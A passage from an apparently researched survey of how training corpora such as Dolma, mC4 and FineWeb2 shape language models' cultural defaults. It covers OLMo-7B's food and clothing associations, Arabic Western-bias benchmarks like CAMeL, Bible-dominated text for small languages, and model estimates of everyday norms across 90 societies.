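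Dolma 3 (2025), the corpus for the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models, is mainly in English. Most of its roughly 6 trillion tokens come from Common Crawl, alongside scientific papers and code. Its developers used a quality classifier to decide which pages to discard and which of the best ones to repeat. Repeating a page gives it more weight in the corpus, as duplicates do, but here the developers choose whose pages count several times. If this classifier has the same social leanings as the one that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt, repeating the pages it rates highest would strengthen those leanings, but nobody appears to have tested it on comparable writing.

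*Common Corpus* (Langlais and colleagues, 2025) depends much less on web crawls. It has about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence, including old books and newspapers, government documents, scientific papers and code. This avoids Common Crawl's link-based ranking, but which places the digitised archives cover still depends partly on which libraries had the money to scan their collections. The archives also lean toward older text. A French newspaper from 1900, for example, is free to use and may contain advice on how to behave at dinner, most of which would seem strange in France today.

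These corpora organise their text by language, source or topic rather than by where the author lives, so it is hard to tell whether their geographic balance is any better than C4's. Covering 1,000 languages helps Khmer speakers, but it doesn't change the balance between American and Nigerian pages in English.

The broadest evidence about change over time comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI training data comes from. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 by 659 organisations in 67 countries. The number of languages and countries represented had grown, but measures that account for how evenly the material is spread across them had not improved significantly since 2013.

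A collection can add many languages and still be almost entirely English. Adding an hour each of 100 other languages to a million hours of English would have this effect. The audit's geography refers to the organisations that made the datasets, not to the people whose words are in them, and its text datasets are largely for post-training. Its findings therefore don't contradict the slow rise of African and Asian web address endings in Common Crawl, which concerns unfiltered pages.

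## Tracing a model's food and clothing answers to its training documents

Audits like the one of C4 describe what is in a corpus, but not how it affects a model's answers. Studying that effect requires a model whose whole corpus can be searched. Few developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI released its model OLMo-7B along with Dolma, the corpus of about 3 trillion tokens it was trained on. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* used both to trace OLMo-7B's answers about different countries' food and clothing to its training data.

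### Dinner with 110 neighbours

The researchers had OLMo-7B complete two prompts for each of 110 countries and regions, which they call cultures. The food prompt was "My neighbor is [culture]. At dinner, he probably likes to eat", and the clothing prompt was "My neighbor is [culture]. He is probably wearing". For each culture and topic, they collected 100 completions each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor", for a total of 33,000 per topic. A second model then extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments from the completions.

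Every prompt names a culture, so the completions are conditioned answers, and because OLMo-7B is a base model, post-training can't be responsible for them.

### How the method links a document to a culture

A web page that mentions both miso soup and Japan isn't necessarily evidence that Japanese people eat miso soup. It could be a list of all the restaurants in a city. The researchers' method, MEMOED, therefore starts by measuring how far a document concentrates on one culture:

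signal-to-noise ratio = log₂ (mentions of the culture / (mentions of all other cultures + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A document that mentions India eight times and other cultures four times in total scores log₂ 2, or 1. With those counts reversed, it scores −1.

A document counts as evidence for a link between a culture and an item if it meets either of these conditions:

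- The ratio is 0 or higher, and the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text OLMo-7B can process at once.
- The ratio is between −1 and 0, and the culture and the item are no more than two sentences apart.

The researchers then calculate

contribution score = documents that count as evidence for the culture and the item / all documents that contain the item

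If 1,000 documents mention a dish and 300 of them count as evidence for India, India's contribution score for that dish is 0.3. The researchers calculate this score for every culture for which the model produced the dish, then rescale the scores to add up to 1. They then calculate each culture's z-score, the number of standard deviations its score lies above the average. If the z-score is at least 2.6, they call the association memorised. Z-scores are unreliable for small groups, so when the model produced an item for five cultures or fewer, they assign the item to the highest-scoring culture, provided that its contribution score is above 1/110.

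### Biryani and roast turkey

OLMo-7B produced biryani for Indian neighbours, and also for Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Singaporean and Iranian ones. India's contribution score is far enough above the others to pass the threshold, so biryani counts as a memorised item for India but not for the other four cultures. The model also produced roast turkey for a range of cultures, but their scores are too even for any to pass, so it doesn't count as memorised for any of them.

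That may seem odd to anyone who associates roast turkey with an American Thanksgiving or a British Christmas. Reporting bias is a likely reason, since English-language recipes for biryani probably mention India much more often than those for roast turkey mention America. MEMOED can only find a link where the text names the culture, so it probably works worst for the countries whose people wrote most of the corpus.

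Items distinctive of one culture are also more likely to pass the threshold. If the model produced an item for n cultures and one culture has all the evidence for it, that culture's z-score is √(n − 1). With six or seven cultures, this is at most 2.45, so the item cannot pass, however strong the evidence. If two cultures share all the evidence equally, each has a z-score of √((n − 2)/2), and neither passes unless the model produced the item for at least 16 cultures. A dish that belongs to both India and Pakistan could easily be credited to only one of them or to neither.

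Lowering the threshold to 2 hardly changed the study's main correlations, and people's judgments broadly agreed with the method. The researchers recruited 257 people who were born in one of eight countries and now live in the United States, and asked them which items were typical of their culture. Agreement with the method was 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food, where 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements included associations that MEMOED classed as memorised between Japan and business suits, and between India and "western style bridal gowns". What people wear to the office or to a wedding is an everyday norm even when it isn't traditional dress.

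### Four kinds of association

About 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct garments were memorised items for at least one culture. The researchers sorted nearly all the other answers into three types.

- A diffuse association is an item that the model produced for at least half of the cultures without a distinctive link to any, such as chicken, rice, jeans or a shirt.
- Cross-culture generalisation is the use of one culture's memorised item for another culture. For example, the model dressed South Korean neighbours in kimonos, which it had memorised for Japan.
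- Weak association generalisation covers vaguer items that seem to derive from other items. "Robe" could come from "kimono", "vegetable and rice" from "biryani", and "black t-shirt" from "t-shirt".

The 46% and 26% count each different item once, however often the model produced it. The shares of actual answers look very different.

| Type | Different foods (%) | Food answers (%) | Different garments (%) | Clothing answers (%) |
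|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 46 | 4.1 | 26 | 0.8 |
| Diffuse | 4 | 79 | 11 | 91 |
| Cross-culture | – | 11 | – | 4 |
| Weak | 39 | 5 | 65 | 3 |

(Cross-culture items have no share of their own in the first and third columns because they are other cultures' memorised items.)

When OLMo-7B described a neighbour's clothes, it named something distinctive of that neighbour's culture in fewer than 1% of answers on average, and it mostly named jeans and shirts. Results varied widely by country. Memorised items made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico, almost 30% for India, 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad.

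The United States is one of the most frequently mentioned cultures in Dolma, yet nearly 96% of its clothing answers were diffuse and only 3% were memorised, probably because many Americans do wear jeans and T-shirts. The "diffuse" category could therefore hide an American default. The study can't show whether OLMo-7B describes a Zambian neighbour as wearing jeans because people wear them all over the world or because so much of its corpus comes from the United States.

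Cross-culture generalisation is not always a mistake. A kimono is a wrong answer for South Korea, but biryani is a correct one for Pakistan, where people eat it. Items the model had memorised for Iran accounted for 6.2% of its clothing answers for Saudi Arabia. Those items include the hijab, which many Saudi women wear.

### What the number of mentions predicts

The researchers compared these patterns with counts from Dolma. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the cultures or items rank in the same order on both quantities.

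| Quantities compared | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention a culture, and its number of memorised items | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| How much more common a diffuse item is than memorised items, and the number of cultures that get it | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Documents on the topic that mention a culture, and how often its items turn up for other cultures | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Documents on the topic that mention a culture, and the share of its answers with other cultures' items | −0.52 | −0.10 |
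| A culture's number of memorised items, and its number of weak generalisations | −0.03 | 0.17 |

The model tends to memorise more items for cultures that the corpus mentions often, and to give those items in answers about other cultures. For food, it also uses other cultures' items more often when answering about rarely mentioned cultures. All but 13 of the 110 cultures had at least one memorised food, but 65 had no memorised garment. Frequency also seems to explain why the model answers with jeans, since almost every diffuse garment is at least 1,000 times as common in Dolma as the memorised ones.

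The first correlation is partly built in, because MEMOED identifies memorised items by counting documents that concentrate on a culture, and a culture with more documents has more chances to pass. The second is better evidence because the researchers define diffuse items by the model's answers alone. They also repeated some of the work on OLMo-7B-0424, a later version with a somewhat different corpus, and found a correlation of 0.83 between mentions and memorised foods. However, they used only ten cultures, drawn from those with the most and the fewest different items, and choosing extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

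The researchers suspected that an item spreads from one culture to another when documents discuss both cultures together. They looked for common topics in such documents for four items. Documents that mention the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia are largely about women's rights and politics, and those that mention kimonos, Japan and South Korea are about fashion and art. But the keywords for kimonos, Japan and El Salvador include "dell" and "laptop", which suggests that some shared documents have nothing to do with dress. These examples don't test the explanation.

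The proportion of training documents that link a dish to the right country may matter more than the number that do. Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, asked two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, in Russian and Ukrainian where various dishes come from. They then searched mC4, a multilingual web corpus, for documents that mention each dish along with a country. The models did better when more documents named the right country, but the proportion that did so predicted their performance better than the number. The models therefore tend to do worse on a dish that often appears with the wrong country, even if the corpus has plenty of correct pages about it. For dishes that belong to both Russia and Ukraine, the models leaned toward Russia when asked in Russian and toward Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. The developers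 of Llama and Qwen have not released their training data, so mC4 is only a stand-in for it.

### Which country follows "I live in"

The neighbour prompts name a country, whereas Schwöbel and colleagues measured the probability that models gave each country as the ending of "I live in". They rephrased the sentence with ChatGPT's help and varied the pronoun to make 955 prompts, then compared the probabilities with each country's number of English speakers. GPT-2, for example, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

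Schwöbel and colleagues say that a model erases a country if the country's share of English speakers is more than three times the probability the model gives it. They measure the total as

erasure = Σ (share of speakers) × log (share of speakers / model's probability)

where the sum includes only the erased countries. Suppose that a country has 6% of the English speakers and the model gives it a probability of 1%. With natural logarithms, it adds 0.06 × log 6, or about 0.11. If the model gives it 3%, the country falls short only by a factor of two and adds nothing.

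Of the 127 countries, 22 were erased by at least one of the ten models, and all ten erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-NeoX roughly reproduced the geography of its corpus. Another part of the shortfall may come from how models split names into pieces. A model splits "Uganda" into several pieces and multiplies their probabilities, so names with more pieces tend to get lower probabilities.

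In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) see no clear reason why a model's probabilities should match the distribution of the world's English speakers across countries rather than, say, the distribution of its users. They also ask whether the measure captures the erasure of Pakistan or only of English speakers in Pakistan. These are fair objections to calling the result a harm, but they don't affect the comparison with the corpus, which doesn't depend on what the right probabilities would be.

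The researchers also tried to reduce erasure by training the smallest GPT-2 model further to lower its erasure score, adjusting only a small subset of its parameters. After five passes through the training prompts, erasure was low both on those prompts and on others they had held back. The improvement was smaller when the held-back prompts used a different verb, such as "reside in". The training also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 5%.

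So a little extra training can override the country frequencies a model learned from its corpus, at least in one kind of sentence. But the training taught GPT-2 only population figures, and nothing about life in those countries. The researchers did not check whether the model's stories or advice changed. A model could complete "I live in" with "Pakistan" at the right rate and still describe an American dinner for everyone.

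### Tracing newer open models

OLMo-7B and GPT-2 are small and old by 2026 standards, but the Allen Institute has also published the training corpora for its later models. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched all 7.4 trillion tokens of pretraining data for OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B for mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then asked the models which of two names was more popular. The resulting rankings correlated with the number of mentions at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. For places alone, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.86.

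The link between mentions and what a model treats as prominent therefore holds in much newer models, and it isn't weaker in the larger one. But the 2,000 names were the most and least mentioned from a larger sample, which again inflates the correlation. Within the most mentioned names, the correlations for the two models were 0.45 and 0.51, and within the least mentioned they were 0.28 and 0.31. Famous names also tend to be mentioned more, with a correlation of 0.76 between Wikipedia page views and mention counts, so it is hard to tell how much the models learned from frequency itself rather than from text about who is famous.

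A model may have learned about items that never appear in its answers. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on facts about things that the corpus mentions very rarely. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity scored 84% on these facts, while the models' own answers scored 54%, although the gap narrowed in larger models. These were general facts, not customs, but if the same is true of food and clothing, OLMo-7B may have learned something about dress even in a culture with no memorised garments, such as Yemen. It may have learned this too weakly for it to appear in 300 completions.

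All of these studies deal with the names of things, but a model can connect miso soup with Japan without having learned whether a guest should drink it straight from the bowl. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying conduct in *One Model, Many Morals*. They gave models moral questions in six languages, including some about ordinary situations, such as whether a trainer's need for a rest is a good excuse for no longer exercising with her. They traced the answers of one model, OLMo-2-32B, with *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, including post-training data.

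Only about 3% of the text in the English answers matched the training data, and the proportion was similar for right and wrong answers. More than 90% of the matching documents came from a web crawl. About 86% of the matched text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% was in its final decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from many sources rather than copying moral verdicts. That is plausible, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because the decision is a short label with little text to match, and the researchers' settings capped the density of matches at 5%, which may have kept the overlap low.

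They also found that 89% of the matching web documents for Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. This result was almost inevitable because the tool looks for identical wording. If OLMo-2-32B had learned a rule from English pages and expressed it in Chinese, the tool would have missed the English pages. This seriously limits what the tool can show about whose norms a model has learned.

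Farid and colleagues say that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on a single type of method for attributing answers to training data may give an incomplete view of the data's influence. None of these tracing studies tested whether a model's answers change when it is retrained without the documents that link a custom to a country.

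## Western defaults in Arabic food, drink and religion

In the study that traced OLMo-7B's answers, every prompt was in English and named a culture. People who write to a chatbot in Arabic may not say where they live, but their language is a strong clue. Most Arabic speakers live in countries where Islam is the main religion and drinking alcohol is uncommon. A model that used this clue would give those countries more weight, so its answers would suit them even if the prompt named no country.

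### How CAMeL measures a Western preference

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models default to Western norms in Arabic. In the example behind the title, a chat model suggests an alcoholic drink to complete an Arabic sentence that mentions Islamic prayer. In everyday Arabic, going for a drink often means coffee or tea.

To find out how common such mistakes are, the researchers built a dataset called CAMeL. It contains 20,368 names of Arab and Western dishes, drinks, clothes, people, cities, authors, football clubs and places of worship. "Western" means European or North American. The names come from the public database Wikidata and from Arabic pages in Common Crawl, which the researchers searched for phrases such as "sister named". Two native speakers then sorted the names found on web pages by culture.

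CAMeL also has 628 prompts, which the researchers made by removing an entity from real Arabic posts on Twitter (now X). Of these, 250 contain an Arab cue. In one, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says what they made today. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about the worst thing the writer has ever eaten.

For each prompt, the researchers paired Arab and Western entities of the same type and calculated

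cultural bias score = pairs in which the model finds the Western entity more probable / all pairs

With 50 Arab and 50 Western dishes, there are 2,500 pairs. If the model assigns a higher probability to the Western dish in 1,000 of them, the score is 40%. A score of 50% means no overall preference. When the prompt has an Arab cue, only Arab entities fit, so a good model should score close to 0%.

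### How the models scored

The researchers tested 16 models, some in two sizes. The table gives the scores of seven of these models, in per cent, on prompts with an Arab cue.

| Model | Training text | Food | Drinks | Places of worship | Average of all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBERT | Formal Arabic | 38 | 42 | 65 | 46 |
| MARBERT | Arabic tweets | 41 | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in many languages | 48 | 52 | 80 | 49 |
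| JAIS | Arabic and English | 54 | 43 | 56 | 51 |
| XLM-R (large) | Common Crawl in many languages | 46 | 46 | 84 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 64 | 66 | 62 | 62 |
| BLOOM | 46 languages, largely web pages | 59 | 57 | 76 | 63 |

No model averaged below 45%, and models trained only on Arabic did only slightly better than most others. GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI did not give users the probabilities the score requires, so the alcohol example doesn't show how often GPT-4 makes this mistake.

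GPT-3.5 and BLOOM preferred Western entities, but several averages are just under 50%, which is closer to indifference than to the Western preference Naous and colleagues describe. The Arab cue also made little difference, which is a more general problem. XLM-R scored 54.0% with the cue and 55.8% on neutral prompts, and ARBERT scored 46.4% and 48.2%. Putting a few examples of Arab entities before the prompt lowered most models' scores, so those models had some relevant knowledge that the cue alone didn't bring out. Adding only the word "Arab" as a label had little effect.

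The scoring method may exaggerate the Western preference. When a model splits a name into several tokens, the score uses the average of their probabilities. Suppose a Western name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1%, 90% and 90%, because its beginning makes the rest easy to guess. The whole name has a probability of about 0.08%, but the average is 60%, so it would beat an Arab name that is a single token with a probability of 1%. This would inflate the scores if models split Western names into more tokens than Arab ones, which seems likely for foreign words in Arabic letters.

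The figures for worship need particular care because CAMeL counts mosques as Arab and churches as Western, although millions of Arabs are Christian. But one prompt is about night prayers during Ramadan, so a church is clearly the wrong answer there.

### Which Arabic corpora lean Western

If models trained only on Arabic still make Western choices, the Arabic text itself may be partly responsible. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model, called a 4-gram model, on each of six Arabic corpora. It predicts a word from the previous three by counting:

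P(word | previous three words) = times all four appear in a row / times the first three appear in a row

Such a model doesn't represent meaning, so the probabilities it assigns to words closely follow the word counts in its corpus. The researchers calculated its cultural bias score on the prompts with an Arab cue.

Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score. An international news corpus came second and the Arabic part of Common Crawl third. The two corpora of local news and a collection of 60 million tweets had the least Western scores.

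Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's result mainly to its subject matter, since many of its Arabic articles are about Western people, places and events. Developers tend to regard Wikipedia as among their best text, and OpenAI used it as an example of good writing for GPT-3's quality filter. Filtering an Arabic corpus in a similar way might therefore make it more Western than the pages it came from. The international news corpus has a related problem, as almost half of its 3.5 million articles come from outlets such as the BBC and CNN or from international bodies such as the United Nations.

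Translation may explain the Western content in Arabic web pages. Naous and colleagues cite an analysis by Thompson and colleagues (2024), which found that a large fraction of the web's text was machine-translated. For example, an English recipe site with an automatic Arabic version adds Arabic text to the corpus without adding Arab recipes. Naous and colleagues also found that models favored Western content more when Arabic prompts were structured more like English, with pronouns such as "I" that Arabic speakers usually leave out because the verb already shows who is acting. Models may have learned to associate such sentences with translated, Western content, which would explain the effect. But Naous and colleagues did not measure how much of their web corpus was translated.

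It is also unclear how far the ranking of corpora applies to larger models. MARBERT learned only from tweets, which had one of the least Western scores, and mBERT learned only from Wikipedia, which had the most Western one. Yet their averages are almost identical (49.3% and 49.2%). The expected difference appears for places of worship and to some extent for food, but mBERT did better on football clubs. The two models also differ in their languages and in how they split words, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. Training a separate copy of the same model on each corpus would be a better test.

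### The same entities in English

In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) found that models handle most types of Arab entity better in English than in Arabic. If Western content in Arabic text were the only cause of the problem, one might expect the reverse. Their dataset, CAMeL-2, has 58,086 entities and 367 prompts, all in both Arabic and English. The prompts include 117 longer passages from which a model must extract an entity, such as the dish in a story about cooking under a mother's supervision.

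The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, extracted the right entity, in per cent.

| Entity | Arabic text: Arab | Arabic text: Western | English text: Arab | English text: Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Football clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

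The gap for places shrinks from 15 percentage points in Arabic to about 1 in English, partly because nearly every English answer is right, which leaves little room for a gap. For food and drinks, Llama did no worse with Arab entities than with Western ones even in Arabic.

Models also had lower cultural bias scores in English than in Arabic for most types of entity. Scores for names and places fell to between 15% and 30%. Food and drinks were again the exception, as models did poorly at choosing Arab ones in both languages.

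### Words with two meanings

Naous and Xu then compared accuracy with how often each entity appears in mC4, which again stands in for the models' undisclosed training data. Models did poorly on some very rare entities and best on those that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. But accuracy fell for entities that appear more than a million times, and it fell more steeply in Arabic than in English.

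Many of these very frequent entities are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" is a rice dish that the cook turns upside down to serve, and the word also means "flipped", so a model can mistake the dish's name for a description. "Lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic, so a model is less likely to misread it. Arabic also lacks capital letters, which in English help distinguish the name "Mark" from the word "mark".

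Naous and Xu ran a larger test on place names, checking an Arabic dictionary for other meanings of the names of the 100 most frequent places in each Arab country. The largest models extracted close to 90% of the names with a single meaning but barely 70% of those with several. Accuracy was lowest for countries where many place names are also ordinary words and highest for the Comoros, where names come from Comorian. A few Western names have the same problem, such as "Yvonne", which can look the same as "iPhone" in Arabic letters.

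Words from other languages written in Arabic script cause similar confusion. For example, the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose spellings often appear in Persian, Urdu and related text.

The way models split text can make this worse. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by merging sequences of letters that often occur together, so a very common word becomes a single token. The dish and the adjective then enter the model as the same token, and the model has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart. The tokeniser usually splits a rarer name into several tokens, and that sequence is unlikely to mean anything else. Models did worst on names that were a single token, especially those with a second meaning. On these names, models with very large Arabic vocabularies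 did worse than those with medium-sized ones. The models also differ in other ways, but this suggests that giving Arabic more tokens does not always help.

These results limit what a count of mentions can show. OLMo-7B memorised more foods from cultures that were mentioned more often. But the Arabic word for "makloube" also means "overturned", so a high count doesn't mean that a model has read much about the dish. Naous and Xu did not count the two meanings separately, so accuracy might still rise steadily with the number of times the word refers to food. Frequency could matter a great deal, but the spelling and the tokeniser also affect how much a model learns from each mention.

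Confusion over word meanings mainly explains why a model fails to recognise an Arab entity. It explains less well why a model chooses beer over tea, because models also preferred Western food and drinks in English, where the names of Arab dishes are rarely also ordinary words. The amount of Western content in the corpus therefore remains a plausible explanation for this preference.

A study of nine Asian languages also suggests that models can be good at recognising local entities without reliably choosing them. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) applied the CAMeL method to languages including Korean, Hindi and Urdu, using Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3. In most of the languages, the models were better at extracting local entities than Western ones. Yet in prompts where only a local entity made sense, they gave the Western one a higher probability, usually in 30–40%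 of pairs. As in Arabic, this share was only slightly higher for neutral prompts. The shares are lower than most in the Arabic study, but the models are newer, and the researchers multiplied the probabilities of a name's tokens instead of averaging them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, possibly because it had more relevant training text.

### Religious questions in Arabic

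A cultural bias score shows what a model rates as probable, not what advice it would give a user. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) studied advice from newer models. They collected 1,623 prompts on subjects such as religion, family, modesty and forbidden conduct, mostly from the logs of an Arabic chatbot whose users had reported inappropriate answers. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it suited an Arabic-speaking audience, and explained their ratings.

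Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84, GPT-5 3.55 and the smaller Qwen3-30B 2.71. Raters cited a secular or Western framing in 28% of Gemini's low ratings (1 or 2) and 33% of GPT-5's, and excessive neutrality in another 18% and 14%. Factual errors were seldom the reason for these low ratings. On vice and forbidden conduct, where Islamic rulings often conflict with liberal norms, GPT-5 averaged only 2.49.

The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which Arab and Western views differ sharply, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle requests for a recipe. The researchers work at the institute that developed Fanar, an Arabic-focused model that tied with Gemini, though outside annotators did the rating. On the answers raters disagreed about most, one gave a 1 and another a 5, often because one wanted a clear Islamic position and the other wanted an even-handed account.

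The models seem to apply more Arab norms when questioned in Arabic. When the researchers translated the questions into English, Gemini's average score fell from 3.92 to 3.26 and GPT-5's fell from 3.62 to 3.18, according to an automatic scorer trained on the human ratings. Even in Arabic, a one-sentence instruction to follow Arab values raised Gemini's average to 4.57, so the model had learned more about these norms than it applied by default.

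Additional Arabic pretraining had surprisingly little effect in this study. The first version of Fanar is Google's Gemma 2 with further pretraining that included Arabic. When the researchers gave both models the same post-training, on dialogues with no particular cultural content, Fanar scored 2.69 and Gemma 2.63. With its own post-training, Fanar scored 3.35. For advice on contested subjects, post-training seems to matter much more than extra Arabic text.

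### Which religion models assume

The advice models give in English also rarely mentions religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and forgiveness, without mentioning religion. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned it, even though the model judging them was meant to count any reference to a faith, a religious practice or a religious leader.

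That figure exaggerates how unusual the models' answers are. The researchers asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion in the answers to 343 questions, then kept the 150 questions with the largest gap between people's expectations and models' answers. The survey described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have raised expectations. One of the 150 was about the age of the universe. The judge was also stricter than its instructions. For example, it gave no credit to a GPT-5.4 answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". Even so, across all 343 questions, people's expectations were only weakly related to whether models mentioned religion (a correlation of 0.26).

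A model that leaves religion out of its advice may still assign one when it describes a person. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) required four models to specify the religion of people they described. When the prompts gave only indirect clues to the people's backgrounds, the models mostly labelled them "Christian" or "unaffiliated". Hindus, Jews and Muslims were rare or absent in most cases. The models described older generations more often as Christian and younger ones more often as unaffiliated.

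This resembles the United States much more than the world, where Muslims and Hindus together make up about 40% of the population. But, as in the example about wearing shoes indoors, a model that always gives the most probable answer could produce this result even if it had learned the right proportions. So the lack of Muslims doesn't show how little of the training data is about them.

Models also treat religions differently when users name them. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared models' answers to people considering converting from one religion to another with their answers to people considering the reverse. Models were consistently more positive about some conversions than about the reverse. The researchers don't call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and what they require of them.

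### Scripture in small languages

Arabic has plenty of text about daily life, so the difficulty is getting models to use it. Many small languages have little such text, because much of what is available is religious. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 (about 70%) of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in the FineWeb2 corpus, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. About a third of the 1,868 combinations have no more than 100 documents.

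Part of the reason is that little else is online in these languages. The programs that identify a page's language also contribute, because the Bible was often the only clean text developers had to train them on for a given language. Such a program will probably recognise scripture more reliably than an argument about football, so a corpus may contain an even smaller share of everyday writing than the web does.

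This text reaches publicly available models. *Apertus* (2025) trained an open model on all 1,811 languages in its version of FineWeb2 and applied quality filters only to the 20 largest. It kept each language's natural share, so scripture makes up a large part of the text in many small languages but probably very little of the whole corpus.

Translation systems depend on the Bible more directly, because its numbered verses make it easy to match sentences across languages. A Johns Hopkins University collection has about 4,000 Bible translations in 1,600 languages, according to *JWSign* (2023). *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, uses Bible texts as one of its main sources of matched sentences. Another source, JW300, consists of Jehovah's Witnesses publications in more than 300 languages. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) relies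 mainly on a Bible translation for Tangkhul, a language of north-east India, and warns that religious text differs from everyday speech in vocabulary, style and sentence structure.

Many speakers of small languages are Christian, so the Bible's religion may suit them even where its customs don't. In the Bible, hosts offer guests water to wash their feet, and Paul tells Christians to greet each other with a kiss. A model whose only text in a language is the Bible could learn these as the normal way to receive a visitor. Or it might translate what it has learned from English and give Western defaults in the local language. Nobody appears to have tested which of these happens.

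## What models assume about etiquette, compared with surveys in 90 societies

The Arabic tests mostly compared Arab items with Western ones. To find out whether models' output reflects how conduct differs among many countries, researchers need people in all of them to answer the same questions. The Global Study of Everyday Norms collected such answers, and Eriksson and colleagues used them in September 2026 to test four models.

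### A survey of 150 scenarios

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate certain behaviours are in certain situations. The survey, carried out in 2023 and 2024, combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing, eating and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party, to make 150 scenarios. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, and the average for one scenario in one society is typically based on about 54 ratings.

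The survey samples aren't representative, and in the average society 70% of the participants were students. Even so, the societies' averages for belief in God correlated at 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys, so the samples do capture some real differences between countries. Some local ethics reviews required researchers to leave questions out. For example, nobody in Saudi Arabia rated kissing, and nobody in Kuwait rated kissing or flirting.

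The survey found that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. People in different countries largely agree on which scenarios are worse. A model could therefore give the same 150 answers for every country and be roughly right in each, even if it had learned nothing about how countries differ.

Tests in a single country can't reveal this problem. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked models to estimate Americans' average ratings of 555 similar scenarios. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings, and GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the people gave their own opinions. But in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's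 everyday norms* (2026), 320 people also estimated American norms, and six models still did clearly better than the average person.

### Two ways to misjudge cultural differences

For each society and scenario, Eriksson and colleagues asked a model five times what average rating people from that society would give. They tested GPT-5 first, then registered their main predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

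They calculated two measures for every scenario. One is

compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey's averages across societies

The other measure is the correlation between the estimates and the survey's averages across societies, which shows whether the model gives higher estimates for societies where people accept the behaviour more. Suppose three countries rate kissing in a park at −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has a compression of 0.4 and a correlation of 1. If it instead estimates 0.4, 0 and −0.4, the compression is the same but the correlation is −1.

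The table gives both measures, averaged over the scenarios. It also gives the correlation across scenarios within a society and the share of respondents whose ratings were further from their society's averages than the model's estimates were.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents the model beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
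| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

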